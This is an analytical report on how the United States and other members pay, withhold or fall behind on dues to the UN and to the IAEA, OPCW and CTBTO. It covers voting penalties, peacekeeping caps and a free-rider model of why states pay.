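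In December 1986 the Assembly gave large contributors much of what they wanted. It kept one vote for each member but agreed that the Fifth Committee should decide budgets by "the broadest possible agreement". The Assembly kept its right to vote, however, and used it in June 2026 over the Lebanon force.

Congress continued to attach conditions to UN funding after 1986. The spending law for fiscal 2026 withholds 10 per cent of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports progress on matters such as audits, whistleblower protection and staff vetting. It also calls for written agreements that would give American auditors access to each organisation's finances, but no UN body had signed one by June 2026.

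### Capping the peacekeeping share

In 1994 Congress limited American payments to 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs, starting with fiscal 1996 funds. The UN was then billing the United States for more than 30 per cent. The law set no conditions that the UN could meet to receive the difference, and the UN did not lower its bills to match the limit. Congress raised the limit temporarily for fiscal years 2001 to 2016, although from 2013 the increase did not always cover the full American rate. Since fiscal 2017 the limit has been 25 per cent again.

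The debt caused by the cap had reached $1.1 billion by 2024. It now grows fairly slowly because the American rate is only a little above 26 per cent. A State Department plan sent to Congress (Guaglianone 2025, *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter*) shows $55 million for 2025–26 that the government could not pay because of the cap. If the cap has added a similar amount each year since 2024, it accounts for about $1.2 billion of the $2.95 billion that the United States owed for peacekeeping at the end of September 2026, and other causes account for more than half.

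A separate law caps the US share of the regular budget at 22 per cent. The cap creates no arrears because the General Assembly lowered its maximum share for any member state to 22 per cent in 2000.

### The 1999 deadline and the Helms–Biden deal

By the late 1990s, overdue payments, policy deductions and the peacekeeping cap had brought the United States close to the Article 19 threshold. The debt had also grown so large that some in Congress doubted withholding still worked. In November 1999, Congress passed a compromise between Senators Jesse Helms, a Republican and fierce critic of the UN, and Joseph Biden, a Democrat. The United States paid enough before the end of the year to keep its vote.

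The Helms–Biden law provided for the United States to pay $926 million of arrears in stages if the UN met certain conditions. The most important were that the UN reduce the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent and of peacekeeping costs from about 31.5 to 25 per cent.

Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, spent much of 2000 persuading other governments to accept lower American rates. The Assembly lowered the ceiling to 22 per cent from 2001 and introduced the present system of peacekeeping levels, which cut the American peacekeeping rate but left it above 25 per cent. Congress decided this was close enough and released the money. The deal left out about $500 million that the United States refused to recognise as a debt, including the sums above the peacekeeping cap.

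Under this bargain, the United States paid money it already owed and got a lasting discount in return. On the 2026 budget, the discount of three percentage points is worth about $104 million a year, which other members pay. Chen says some governments resented this, but most concluded that keeping the United States engaged was worth the price.

The threat of losing its General Assembly vote can explain why the United States paid something before 1 January 2000. It explains the rest of the $926 million less well, because Congress had tied those payments to lower assessment rates and other reforms. The episode is therefore good evidence that a large debtor will pay enough to stay below the Article 19 threshold, but poor evidence that the threat can make it pay in full.

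### UNESCO, where the vote was lost

The United States did lose its vote in the General Conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. It stopped paying UNESCO as soon as the agency admitted Palestine as a member in October 2011, as the laws of 1990 and 1994 required. It lost the vote in November 2013, under a rule much like Article 19.

From fiscal 2012 until it left UNESCO in 2018, the United States withheld more than $600 million from the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could not pay until Congress, in its spending law for fiscal 2023, let the president waive the funding ban if this would help to counter Chinese influence or serve other national interests. President Biden did so in June 2023, and the United States rejoined the following month. For fiscal 2025 he asked Congress for $75 million towards UNESCO's dues and $25 million towards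 the old debt.

The return was brief. The State Department announced a second withdrawal in July 2025, but the United States remains a member until it takes effect on 31 December 2026. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) gives the date of the announcement as the date of the withdrawal.

A penalty can't easily make a government pay when its own law forbids payment. The Obama administration would have had to persuade Congress to change the law, and few members of Congress cared about a vote at UNESCO. In 1999, by contrast, Congress passed the law that released the money. The General Assembly and UNESCO also do not matter equally to Washington, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of domestic law. But it shows that even the largest contributor can lose its vote and may accept the loss for years.

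UNESCO's members also knew that admitting Palestine would cost the agency the American contribution, 22 per cent of its budget, and they went ahead. Withholding is a much weaker threat when other governments care more about the decision than the money.

### No regular dues in 2025, then three payments in 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations. The review was meant to take 180 days, and the administration held back most payments while it waited for the result. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, but made no decision about many others. The Congressional Research Service reported that the administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have ended funding for the UN regular budget and peacekeeping.

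The United States paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the administration paid the UN nothing at all that year, but this is doubtful for peacekeeping. By October 2025 the State Department planned to pay $354 million for the missions in Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and in November it raised the total for peacekeeping to $684 million. Schaefer (2026) listed the $684 million as paid in his April 2026 testimony to Congress, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*. Some of it may have reached the UN only in 2026.

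On 3 February 2026 the president signed a spending law that preserved money for the UN, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that lobbies for UN funding. The United States paid about $160 million toward the regular budget later that month. Guterres had just warned of "imminent financial collapse", so either the warning or the new law could explain the timing. The payment only slightly reduced the US regular budget debt, which Reuters put at $2.19 billion at the start of the month.

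In April the United States circulated two diplomatic notes that listed nine "quick-hit" reforms as conditions for more money. According to Reuters, citing the development news site Devex, the reforms included changes to UN pensions, less business-class travel, fewer senior posts, a 10 per cent cut in long-standing peacekeeping missions that Washington considered ineffective, and steps to limit Chinese influence. The UN's spokesman replied that some of the decisions belonged to member states.

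On 4 August the State Department told Congress it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $125 million for operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some Republicans objected that the plan did too little about staffing and the agency for Palestinian refugees. The UN's spokesman said it had received $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and the $725 million on 15 September, and that the United States no longer risked losing its vote in 2027 under Article 19 (Reuters, *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*).

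The two regular budget payments the United States made in 2026 total $885 million, $126 million more than its gross dues of $759 million for the year. It has therefore stopped adding to its regular budget debt, at least for now, and has paid off a small part of it. No further payment appears in reports from October.

In the autumn of 2025, Chen had estimated in casquebleu that American arrears might pass $5.3 billion in 2026 and that the country might have to pay about $1 billion to keep its vote. The February and September payments together come to $987 million, close to his figure. But Chen thought it very unlikely that the administration would pay so much, and he expected the United States to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028.

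He was wrong about 2027, but the United States could still lose its vote in 2028. Its dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping come to about $2.2 billion a year, so the threshold of two years' dues is roughly $4.4 billion, and it owed $4.26 billion at the end of September. To keep its vote for another year, it would therefore have to pay about a full year's dues, more than twice the total of its three payments in 2026.

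### Paying for some missions and not others

A government that dislikes part of the UN's regular budget can only underpay the whole bill. It can withhold money from a particular peacekeeping mission, however, because each mission normally has its own account and the UN bills for it separately. Congress makes it easier for the executive to choose which missions to pay for by voting a lump sum for peacekeeping and usually letting the executive divide it.

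Congress had made $1.44 billion available for peacekeeping dues, including money carried over from the previous year. It cancelled $361 million of this in 2025, and the State Department's plan of 14 November also deducted $393 million that the president had proposed to cancel. The remaining $684 million covered about half of what the United States was billed for 2025–26. The table shows how the department divided it, in millions of dollars.

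| Mission or account | American share, 2025–26 | Planned payment | Part paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti support office | 78.3 | 75.0 | 96% |
| Lebanon | 158.3 | 139.6 | 88% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 251.2 | 214.0 | 85% |
| Cyprus | 9.5 | 5.1 | 54% |
| Golan Heights (Disengagement Observer Force) | 19.9 | 8.3 | 42% |
| Central African Republic | 339.4 | 113.5 | 33% |
| Abyei (Sudan–South Sudan border) | 89.3 | 28.7 | 32% |
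| Western Sahara | 20.4 | 6.0 | 29% |
| South Sudan | 342.9 | 93.6 | 27% |
| Kosovo | 13.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Mali (closed), tribunals and Peacebuilding Fund | 20.0 | 0 | 0% |

The department planned to pay everything the 25 per cent cap allowed for Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of Congo, after deducting any credits. The percentages for other missions are low partly because the department paid only up to the date when the Security Council next had to renew each mission. The planned payment for South Sudan, for example, is 27 per cent of the annual bill but 59 per cent of the bill for July to December 2025.

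The Haiti office is the clearest example of how the government chose which bills to pay. The Security Council had created the office only weeks earlier, at American urging, to support a force against criminal gangs. The department told Congress that a collapse of the Haitian state could send a wave of illegal migrants to the United States. It paid nothing for the UN mission in Kosovo, although that bill was only $13 million and the United States had the same legal duty to pay it.

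Selective payment affects the missions less than the table suggests. Since 2019 the Assembly has let the UN manage the cash of its active missions as a single pool, so money paid for the mission in Lebanon can help fund the one in South Sudan for a while. Selective payment still lets an administration show Congress that it pays only for the missions it supports.

### The arguments for and against withholding

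Supporters of withholding object that the United States has only one vote in the General Assembly, though its dues exceed those of 184 other members combined. Schaefer, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that withholding has historically been the most effective way to impose budget discipline on the UN.

Schaefer has some strong examples. The Assembly changed its budget process within sixteen months of the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment, and it lowered the assessment ceiling within about a year of Helms–Biden. He also credits the present withholding with cutting the regular budget by $270 million, which he calls the largest cut in the UN's history, and with eliminating more than 2,900 posts and cutting peacekeeping budgets by 15 per cent.

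The recent cuts are harder to classify as reforms. Guterres proposed the budget that cut the posts and the Assembly approved it, but both acted under pressure from the cash shortage. In peacekeeping, the shortage itself came closer to determining the cuts. The UN planned to send home about a quarter of its peacekeepers, or 13,000 to 14,000 troops and police, according to Daily Sabah's *UN to slash peacekeeping forces by 25% amid budget pressures*. Schaefer counts the reduction as an American success, but the Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* describes missions shrinking even though the Security Council had not changed their mandates. The United States did not need to default to shrink peacekeeping, because it can use its veto in the Council to block the renewal of any mission it considers wasteful. It had already pressed the Council to close the Lebanon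 force.

In January 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that the bureau responsible for the UN had struggled to find practical indicators of progress on management reform.

Another argument for withholding is that the American constitution gives Congress control over public spending, so a foreign assembly cannot oblige it to vote money. That is correct within the United States, but international law does not accept a country's domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The argument also applies poorly to 2025. Congress enacted the peacekeeping cap and the PLO laws, but the president held back much of the money missing in 2025 after Congress had approved it.

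Most other governments consider withholding a clear breach of the Charter. India's delegate, quoted by Business Standard, called "full, timely and unconditional payment" an obligation of every member. Speaking at a United Nations meeting for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, Uruguay's delegate complained that one state had failed to pay although it could. The United States has claimed since 1965 that it may make exceptions for "strong and compelling reasons", but the Assembly has never accepted this.

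Withholding also delays payment to states that supply troops and equipment, and people in conflict zones lose protection. Some of the harm falls on the United States, because missions it supports run short of money too. Members of Congress who oppose withholding add that it weakens American diplomats and lets China and Russia gain influence. The June 2026 negotiations on peacekeeping provide some evidence for this. China, with Russian support, tried to cut many human rights posts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026), but European and other delegations saved most of them.

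Even those who accept withholding as a tactic have reason to object to how the United States used it in 2025. Withholding works as a threat only if the UN knows what will end it. Schaefer himself complains that the review dragged on, that the administration rarely explained its decisions, and that receiving no money disrupts an organisation far more than receiving it late. He argues that the United States has to pay when it gets the reforms it asked for. Its record on this is mixed. Congress released the money after the Assembly lowered the ceiling in 2000, even though its conditions were not fully met, but Congress had kept withholding after the Assembly changed the budget process in 1986.

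### Why the United States paid in September 2026

The State Department did not answer when Reuters asked why it was paying. The three main possible explanations are the American vote in the Assembly, the reforms, and the speech President Trump was due to give there later in September.

Trump's speech best explains the timing of the payment. The $725 million arrived a week before the leaders' meetings began, and a president who has just made a payment faces an easier audience than one who comes as the UN's largest debtor. But the speech does not explain why the amount was so large, and Trump had made no regular budget payment before the same meeting in 2025. The American fiscal year also ended on September 30, after which money that Congress had voted for fiscal 2026 might have become harder to use.

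The closest thing to an official reason was reform. In August an American official told Reuters that any payment would depend on the UN continuing to reform. By then the Assembly had approved smaller budgets for both the regular account and peacekeeping, so the administration could claim results. But there is little sign that the UN had met the nine conditions set in April. Several of them, such as new pension rules, would normally need the Assembly's approval, and its main session had hardly begun. The Republicans who objected in August clearly did not think the UN had done enough.

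Keeping its vote explains the amount the United States paid better than rewarding reform or rescuing the UN's finances does. The year's payments came very close to the $1 billion that Chen had estimated, and they left US arrears just below the threshold for losing the vote. A government with either of the other aims could have paid any sum, so it would be a coincidence if it paid about the minimum needed to keep its vote.

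This explanation has two problems. The Article 19 test is applied on 1 January, so a government concerned only about its vote could have waited until December to pay. Also, some of the strongest supporters of withholding do not think the vote matters much. Schaefer told Congress in April that losing the General Assembly vote would be "not ideal", but that the United States would keep its Security Council vote and could still use it to protect American interests.

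The UN's finances may also have mattered. In May its managers had expected the regular budget to run out of cash in August. Ronny Patz, a UN finance expert at the German think tank IDOS, told Reuters that without a large American payment the UN might have trouble paying salaries in the last months of the year. The administration wanted a smaller UN, but it also used the Security Council for its own purposes in Haiti and Gaza, and a UN that could not pay its staff would have been of little use there.

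Most likely, the administration paid roughly what it needed to keep the US vote in the General Assembly, timed the payment to the speech or the end of the fiscal year, and could cite the reforms when defending it to Congress. The evidence is circumstantial, since no official has said publicly that the vote was the reason. A better test will come in 2027, when keeping the vote will cost far more.

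## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors are paid

Much of the American objection to paying UN dues concerns how the UN spends the money. Inspecting other countries' nuclear plants and chemical weapons has wider support in Washington, so the bodies that do this work might find it easier to collect their dues. Three of them rely on assessed contributions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes civil uses of nuclear technology and applies safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and verifies that states destroy any chemical weapons they hold. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions.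 It can prepare for on-site inspections but cannot carry them out, because the test-ban treaty is not in force.

All three organizations base members' contributions on the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. The United States and China therefore pay the most to each.

### How the IAEA charges for safeguards

The IAEA's 180 members owe it €439 million for 2026, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). Part of the assessment is in dollars, and this total counts each dollar as one euro. Safeguards account for €172.4 million, or 39 per cent. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) overstated the share, at least for 2026, when it complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave technical help for developing countries dependent on voluntary money.

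The International Atomic Energy Agency first sets a base rate for each member. The largest payer's rate is 25 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at the UN, and states that pay the UN minimum of 0.001 per cent stay at that rate. The agency multiplies every other member's UN rate by 0.962 so that the rates add up to 100 per cent. Each member pays its base rate towards everything except safeguards, for which the agency makes a second calculation.

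The IAEA has long reduced safeguards dues for poorer members, a practice it calls shielding, but this relief is almost phased out. In the 2000s the agency sorted shielded members into four categories and began raising their payments yearly over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years, depending on the category. The first three categories now pay their full base rates. The fourth pays 88 per cent of its base rate in 2026 and should reach 100 per cent in 2032. Another 23 members joined after the phase-out began and pay the full rate because they are not among the least developed countries.

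The remaining 32 members are unshielded and cover whatever the others do not pay. Each member's safeguards bill is therefore

base rate × total safeguards cost × *m*

where *m* is 0.88 for the fourth category and 1 for other members that are not in the unshielded group. For the unshielded,

*m* = 1 + 0.12 × *C* ÷ *U*

where *C* is the sum of the fourth category's base rates and *U* is the sum of the unshielded members' base rates. Suppose *C* is 10 per cent and *U* is 70 per cent. The fourth category would pay 8.8 per cent of the safeguards cost and the unshielded members 71.2 per cent. Each unshielded member's safeguards bill would rise by 1.7 per cent, and the relief would cost the group about €2.1 million in total.

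The saving for a small state is modest too. A fourth-category member with Kenya's UN rate would have a base rate of about 0.036 per cent. It would owe about €96,000 for the agency's other work and €55,000 for safeguards, roughly €7,000 less than without the relief.

### Late dues and voluntary money at the IAEA

The United States and China are responsible for about 45 per cent of the IAEA's dues and have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network article by two former officials. That share of the 2026 assessment is just under €200 million. The base rates alone come to about €110 million for the United States and about €84 million for China.

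The International Atomic Energy Agency's accounts for 2025 showed €124.2 million in unpaid regular dues, nearly a third of the year's assessment. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called the increase unprecedented. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had money for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid by then, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

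The shortage does not seem to have caused large cuts in 2025, when the agency used 99.8 per cent of its regular budget. Its inspectors carry out almost 3,000 verification visits and similar field activities each year. APLN warns that financial uncertainty can force the agency to reschedule or drop planned work, but gives no figure for lost inspections.

Under Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute, a member loses its vote when it owes two years of dues, unless it cannot pay. Article 19 of the UN Charter has the same threshold and exception. APLN says this is the IAEA's only sanction and has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. Even if that is true, it offers little protection against a cash shortage, because two years of American dues come to about half the agency's annual budget. The agency could run out of money long before the United States lost its vote.

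Voluntary money, which the IAEA calls extrabudgetary funding, covers some of what its regular budget does not. APLN traces this reliance to a group of mainly Western contributors that began pressing for frozen budgets across the UN system in the 1980s. They first wanted no growth after inflation, and later no growth in cash terms, which means a real cut every year that prices rise. Meanwhile, the IAEA gained members and took on demanding inspections in Iraq and Iran. Governments that had insisted on a small budget then paid separately for the tasks they considered vital. Voluntary money has also helped pay for equipment and for new safeguards laboratories near Vienna.

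The United States has long been a major voluntary donor, and China has become a significant one. A budget document on OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* page, which tracks how the White House budget office releases money, sets aside $95 million for the IAEA in an account used for voluntary contributions. That is nearly as much as a year of American dues. A government that pays its dues late while funding projects it chooses gains influence over what the agency does, and APLN worries that this weakens the agency's neutrality.

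### Charging states that hold chemical weapons

The OPCW is much smaller, with a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, according to the OPCW (2025). Members' dues provide €80 million of the budget. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) charges the United States €17.6 million, China €16.2 million, Japan €5.6 million and Germany €4.6 million. Kenya's bill is €29,908, and the smallest is €800. Members must pay within 30 days of the request or by 1 January, whichever is later.

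The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a second kind of charge, which has no equivalent at the UN. A state that possesses chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. Under Articles IV and V, it must also pay for the OPCW's checks on the weapons and on the factories that made them, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. States with the same national income can therefore pay very different amounts.

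These payments reimburse the OPCW for inspections it has already carried out and paid for, so when an inspected state pays late, the organisation has to cover the cost in the meantime. In November 2025 the OPCW's members, meeting as the Conference of the States Parties, strongly urged states behind on these reimbursements to pay immediately. They appealed separately to 32 states in arrears on their ordinary dues. The decision does not name the states or give the amounts.

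The rule now raises very little, mainly because the United States finished destroying the last large declared stockpile in 2023. The OPCW expected €247,835 in reimbursements for 2026 and €187,155 for 2027, less than 1 per cent of its verification budget in either year. Possessors pay less as they disarm, but the inspectorate still has to check that nobody rearms. It does this mostly by visiting civilian chemical plants, and all members share the cost through their dues.

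Another weakness of charging the inspected state is that it may be unable to pay. In Syria, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government had never declared. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, and the OPCW (2026) reported in the spring that its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025. They had taken 19 samples and were reviewing tens of thousands of documents. Syria's ordinary dues are €4,850 a year, and a country emerging from civil war could hardly pay for an operation on this scale. The other members agreed to fund the mission mainly through voluntary contributions and added €438,498 left over from 2023.

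That leftover money came mostly from late payments. Dues that arrive too late for the OPCW to use in the intended year count as a cash surplus under its rules, and the OPCW ordinarily returns that surplus to members. In 2025 members made an exception and let it keep the entire 2023 surplus of €3.4 million, most of it for cybersecurity and protecting buildings. The UN's old rule was harsher because it also required the UN to refund money it had never received.

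### The chemical inspectors run short

On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack* (2026) puts the missing sum at about €20 million.

The United States, the largest payer, was responsible for most of the shortfall. By October it had paid only 20 per cent of its dues for the year, the American weapons expert Greg Koblentz told Reuters in a story carried by The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it paid nothing more before the meeting, it still owed about €14 million, or 70 per cent of the shortfall. ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP*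 (2026), a Russian report based on *The Washington Post*, gives the American bill as about $90 million, but that is roughly the whole organisation's budget.

The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, enough for about five weeks. Dallafior asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December while managers revised their plans for 2027. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026) gives the date as 1 January, but Dallafior's email to staff also referred to December.

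The pause included deployments to Syria, even though voluntary contributions paid for part of them. According to El Balad, Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but both gifts were for specified purposes such as Syria and training, so neither could fill the gap in the general budget. Money for a particular mission is of limited use when the organisation cannot pay its other costs, such as travel, security and equipment.

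This is the clearest recent case of unpaid dues interrupting weapons inspectors' work, though Dallafior's announcement did not say how many visits would be lost. In the spring, inspectors had yet to visit around 80 suspected Syrian sites, so even a short pause delays many first visits.

A fall in the number of industry inspections is weaker evidence. Members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the 2027 figure as a "return", so the 2026 programme was 31 inspections, or 13 per cent, below the usual number. But members chose the lower figure in November 2025, before anyone had failed to pay for 2026, so it may simply reflect a tight budget.

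It is also unclear whether the United States was withholding payment or was just late, as its new fiscal year had begun only in October. The State Department told *The Washington Post* that it continually assesses whether the OPCW can manage American taxpayers' money responsibly, which suggests it was withholding payment deliberately. But on 24 November a spokesman declined to discuss specific payments and said the department valued both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*.

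The threat of losing its vote gave the United States no reason to pay quickly. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same two-year threshold and exception. If the United States owed nothing from earlier years and paid nothing more until the end of 2027, it would owe about €32 million, or nine tenths of two years' dues. The threshold would be about €35 million, so it could still vote in 2028.

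### The test-ban body's one-year rule

The CTBTO is stricter. Under the 1996 resolution that created it, a state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the bill loses its vote until it pays. Members can make an exception for a state that could not pay. The rule is temporary because the test-ban treaty, once in force, will apply the usual two-year threshold.

The United States lost its CTBTO vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). It would have kept its vote under a rule like Article 19, because it owed less than two years' dues. Its share was nearly a quarter of a budget of about $100 million, so two years' dues would have been at least $44 million. CTBTO officials warned that they could not complete the network of monitoring stations without the American money, and they feared that other countries would start to withhold too.

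The Bush administration opposed ratifying the treaty, and from 2001 it reportedly declined to pay for preparations for on-site inspections. The United States was probably also late or short with money for other work. Its $38 million debt had built up since 2002 at roughly $7 million a year, or around 30 per cent of its dues. For inspection preparations to account for all of it, they would have had to take up about 30 per cent of the organisation's budget at a time when it was building monitoring stations around the world.

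The CTBTO's budget was about $130 million a year in the early 2020s. Its weekly *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the states that have paid but not the amounts.

| 2026 list | Paid in full | Paid in part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 72 | 37 |
| 10 May | 79 | 34 |
| 26 July | 94 | 27 |

The United States had paid nothing towards its 2026 CTBTO dues by late July. It was not among the full or partial payers in the CTBTO's April list, the first in the table, or in the May and July lists. China and Russia had paid part of their dues by April but had not paid in full by July. Part payment is not always a sign of trouble, since 13 of the 37 states that had paid in part by 12 April, including Japan and Spain, had paid the rest by 26 July.

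By then, 94 of the CTBTO's 187 member states had paid in full. If their UN rates are a fair guide, these states were assessed about half of the year's dues, while the United States and China together were assessed more than two fifths. By the end of April, 55 per cent of UN members had paid their regular budget dues in full, compared with only 42 per cent of CTBTO members by 10 May.

The lists provide little evidence of whether the one-year rule works, because a state that wants to keep its vote has no reason to pay in July if it can wait until the following January. A list from early 2027 would be a better test. The rule should at least affect the United States sooner than the other rules do. If the United States leaves its 2026 bill unpaid, it will lose its CTBTO vote in 2027, before a two-year rule could apply to the same debt.

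### Whether inspectorates collect more than the UN

A smaller share of the money is missing at the IAEA and the OPCW than at the UN, but the difference is not great.

| | UN regular budget | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $3.45 billion | €439 million | €83 million | About $130 million (early 2020s) |
| American rate | 22% | 25% before the safeguards adjustment | 22% | About 22% |
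| Unpaid | $1.57 billion, end of 2025 | €124 million, 2025 accounts | About €20 million, November 2026 | Half of members not fully paid, July 2026 |
| Unpaid as a share of a year's budget | 42% | Nearly a third | A quarter | – |
| Vote lost when | Arrears reach two years' dues | Arrears reach two years' dues | Arrears reach two years' dues | Any bill is a year overdue |

The UN and IAEA figures include debts from earlier years, and the dates differ, so small gaps between the percentages mean little. The order also depends on how much the United States paid. It paid nothing towards the UN regular budget in 2025, but paid a fifth of its OPCW dues in 2026. Other members may have paid a smaller share of their dues to the OPCW than to the UN. Excluding the American debt, the OPCW was still owed about €6 million in November, roughly a tenth of the other members' dues for the year. The comparable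 figure for the UN regular budget was about 6 per cent at the end of September.

The inspectorates may have had less trouble collecting contributions before 2025. The OPCW's 2023 surplus, which came mostly from late payments, equalled only about 4 per cent of its current budget. The EU has called the IAEA's arrears unprecedented, which suggests they used to be smaller. Such an advantage could have several causes, and recent events allow a rough test of each.

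The simplest explanation is that the bills are small. The OPCW bills the United States about a fortieth of what it owes for the UN regular budget, and the United States still left most of the OPCW bill unpaid. Another 32 states were behind with the OPCW, although many members owe it less than €10,000 a year. The paperwork may be a bigger burden than the money for a small state, while a large state's government may pay so little attention to a small bill that nobody pushes to pay it.

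The United Nations (2023) reported that some states' shares of the costs of the conferences that review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been outstanding since 1995, though most states did pay. These conferences are cheap, and their narrow mandate should also help, since it gives members less to object to. They have no inspectors, so they are only a partial comparison.

The idea that states pay for what protects them has fared worst. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified two such agencies as directly advancing American national security, yet both faced limits on their funding. Erath (2026), writing from the arms control side, made the case for paying in *Time To Fund the OPCW*. Koblentz (2026) complains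 in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Specialists agreed that the work was valuable, but this did not produce the money. Such agreement may have more effect on voluntary gifts, which a government can direct to the sites or countries that worry it most.

Differences in membership explain little, because the three organizations have nearly the same members. The OPCW has 193, the CTBTO 187 and the IAEA 180. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the test-ban treaty, but none is a large contributor.

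The recent arrears most likely arose because the Trump administration withheld most payments during its review of international organisations. Inspectorates that had little in common with the UN's political bodies then ran short of money at about the same time as the UN. China's late payments worsened the shortfall at the IAEA, as they had at the UN. When two members provide over 40 per cent of the income, their own budget decisions can affect the organisations' finances more than any difference in the work the organisations do.

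Neither the United States nor China has tried to close the inspectorates down. The State Department says it supports the OPCW's mission, and the United States has given the IAEA large sums beyond its dues. Both countries also have less to fear from nuclear inspectors than most members do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, so the two countries pay nearly half the cost of a system that mainly checks others. The OPCW inspects chemical plants in both countries and verified the destruction of the American chemical weapons stockpile, but the United States had already agreed to give those weapons up.

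None of these cases shows whether a large payer would keep funding inspectors who accused it of breaking the rules. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for a serious breach, the repeated use of poison gas, but Syria's unpaid dues could never have threatened the OPCW's budget. Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the suspension was the first such sanction and that the Executive Council lifted it in July 2026.

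## Why states pay, and whether stronger penalties would help

A government can value an organisation's work and still leave its dues unpaid, as the United States did with the chemical weapons inspectors in 2026. The usual economic explanation is that peace and disarmament are public goods. Every country benefits from them whether or not it has paid, so each government has a reason to be a free rider and let others pay.

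### The free-rider calculation

Suppose a state owes dues of *d*, and each extra dollar the organisation spends is worth *b* dollars to that state alone. Refusing to pay brings a penalty that the state values at *P*. If it considers nothing else, it pays when

*b* × *d* + *P* > *d*

The penalty therefore has to be worth more than (1 − *b*) × *d*. For example, an organisation might have a budget of $1 billion and produce $3 of benefits in total for its members with each dollar it spends, divided in the same proportions as the dues.

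| | Small payer | Large payer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dues and of benefits | 0.04% | 22% |
| Dues | $400,000 | $220 million |
| Benefit to all members from its payment | $1.2 million | $660 million |
| Its own part of that benefit | $480 | $145.2 million |
| Penalty needed to make it pay | Over $399,520 | Over $74.8 million |

A default by the small state would have almost no effect on the organisation. A default by the large state would remove more than a fifth of the budget and cost that state $145 million in benefits. A penalty of only 34 cents per dollar of dues is therefore enough to make the large state pay, while the small state needs a penalty of almost a dollar. But the total penalty needed is nearly 190 times as large for the large state, and Article 19 takes one vote from each. If that vote is worth $1 million a year to both, losing it is a large enough penalty to make the small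 state pay, but not the large one.

The penalty needed to make the large payer pay depends on its share of the benefit. If that share were 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $154 million, and if it were above a third, the payer would pay without any penalty.

The calculation also leaves out what a large payer can gain by withholding. Chen cites research that treats budget cuts as a way for governments to control an international bureaucracy that pursues its own aims. On 3 June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the United States would keep using its UN dues as leverage for reform, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch* (2026). If withholding brought the large payer concessions worth $50 million a year, the penalty would have to exceed about $125 million. Global Issues' opinion article *UN Faces Financial & Liquidity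 Crisis as Global Pandemic Rages* (2020) criticized the UN for repeatedly accepting unrelated conditions since the 1980s to get withheld money released. Such deals give large payers another reason to withhold.

The model predicts who owes the money better than it predicts how many states pay. At the end of June 2010, 100 members owed the regular budget $827 million, and eight years later 86 members owed $1.4 billion, according to the United Nations' *Amélioration de la situation financière de l’Organisation des Nations Unies* (2019). The debt grew and became more concentrated while the penalty stayed the same. But the model also predicts that small states will free ride most, and most of them pay. Some pay within 30 days, although missing that deadline has no consequence.

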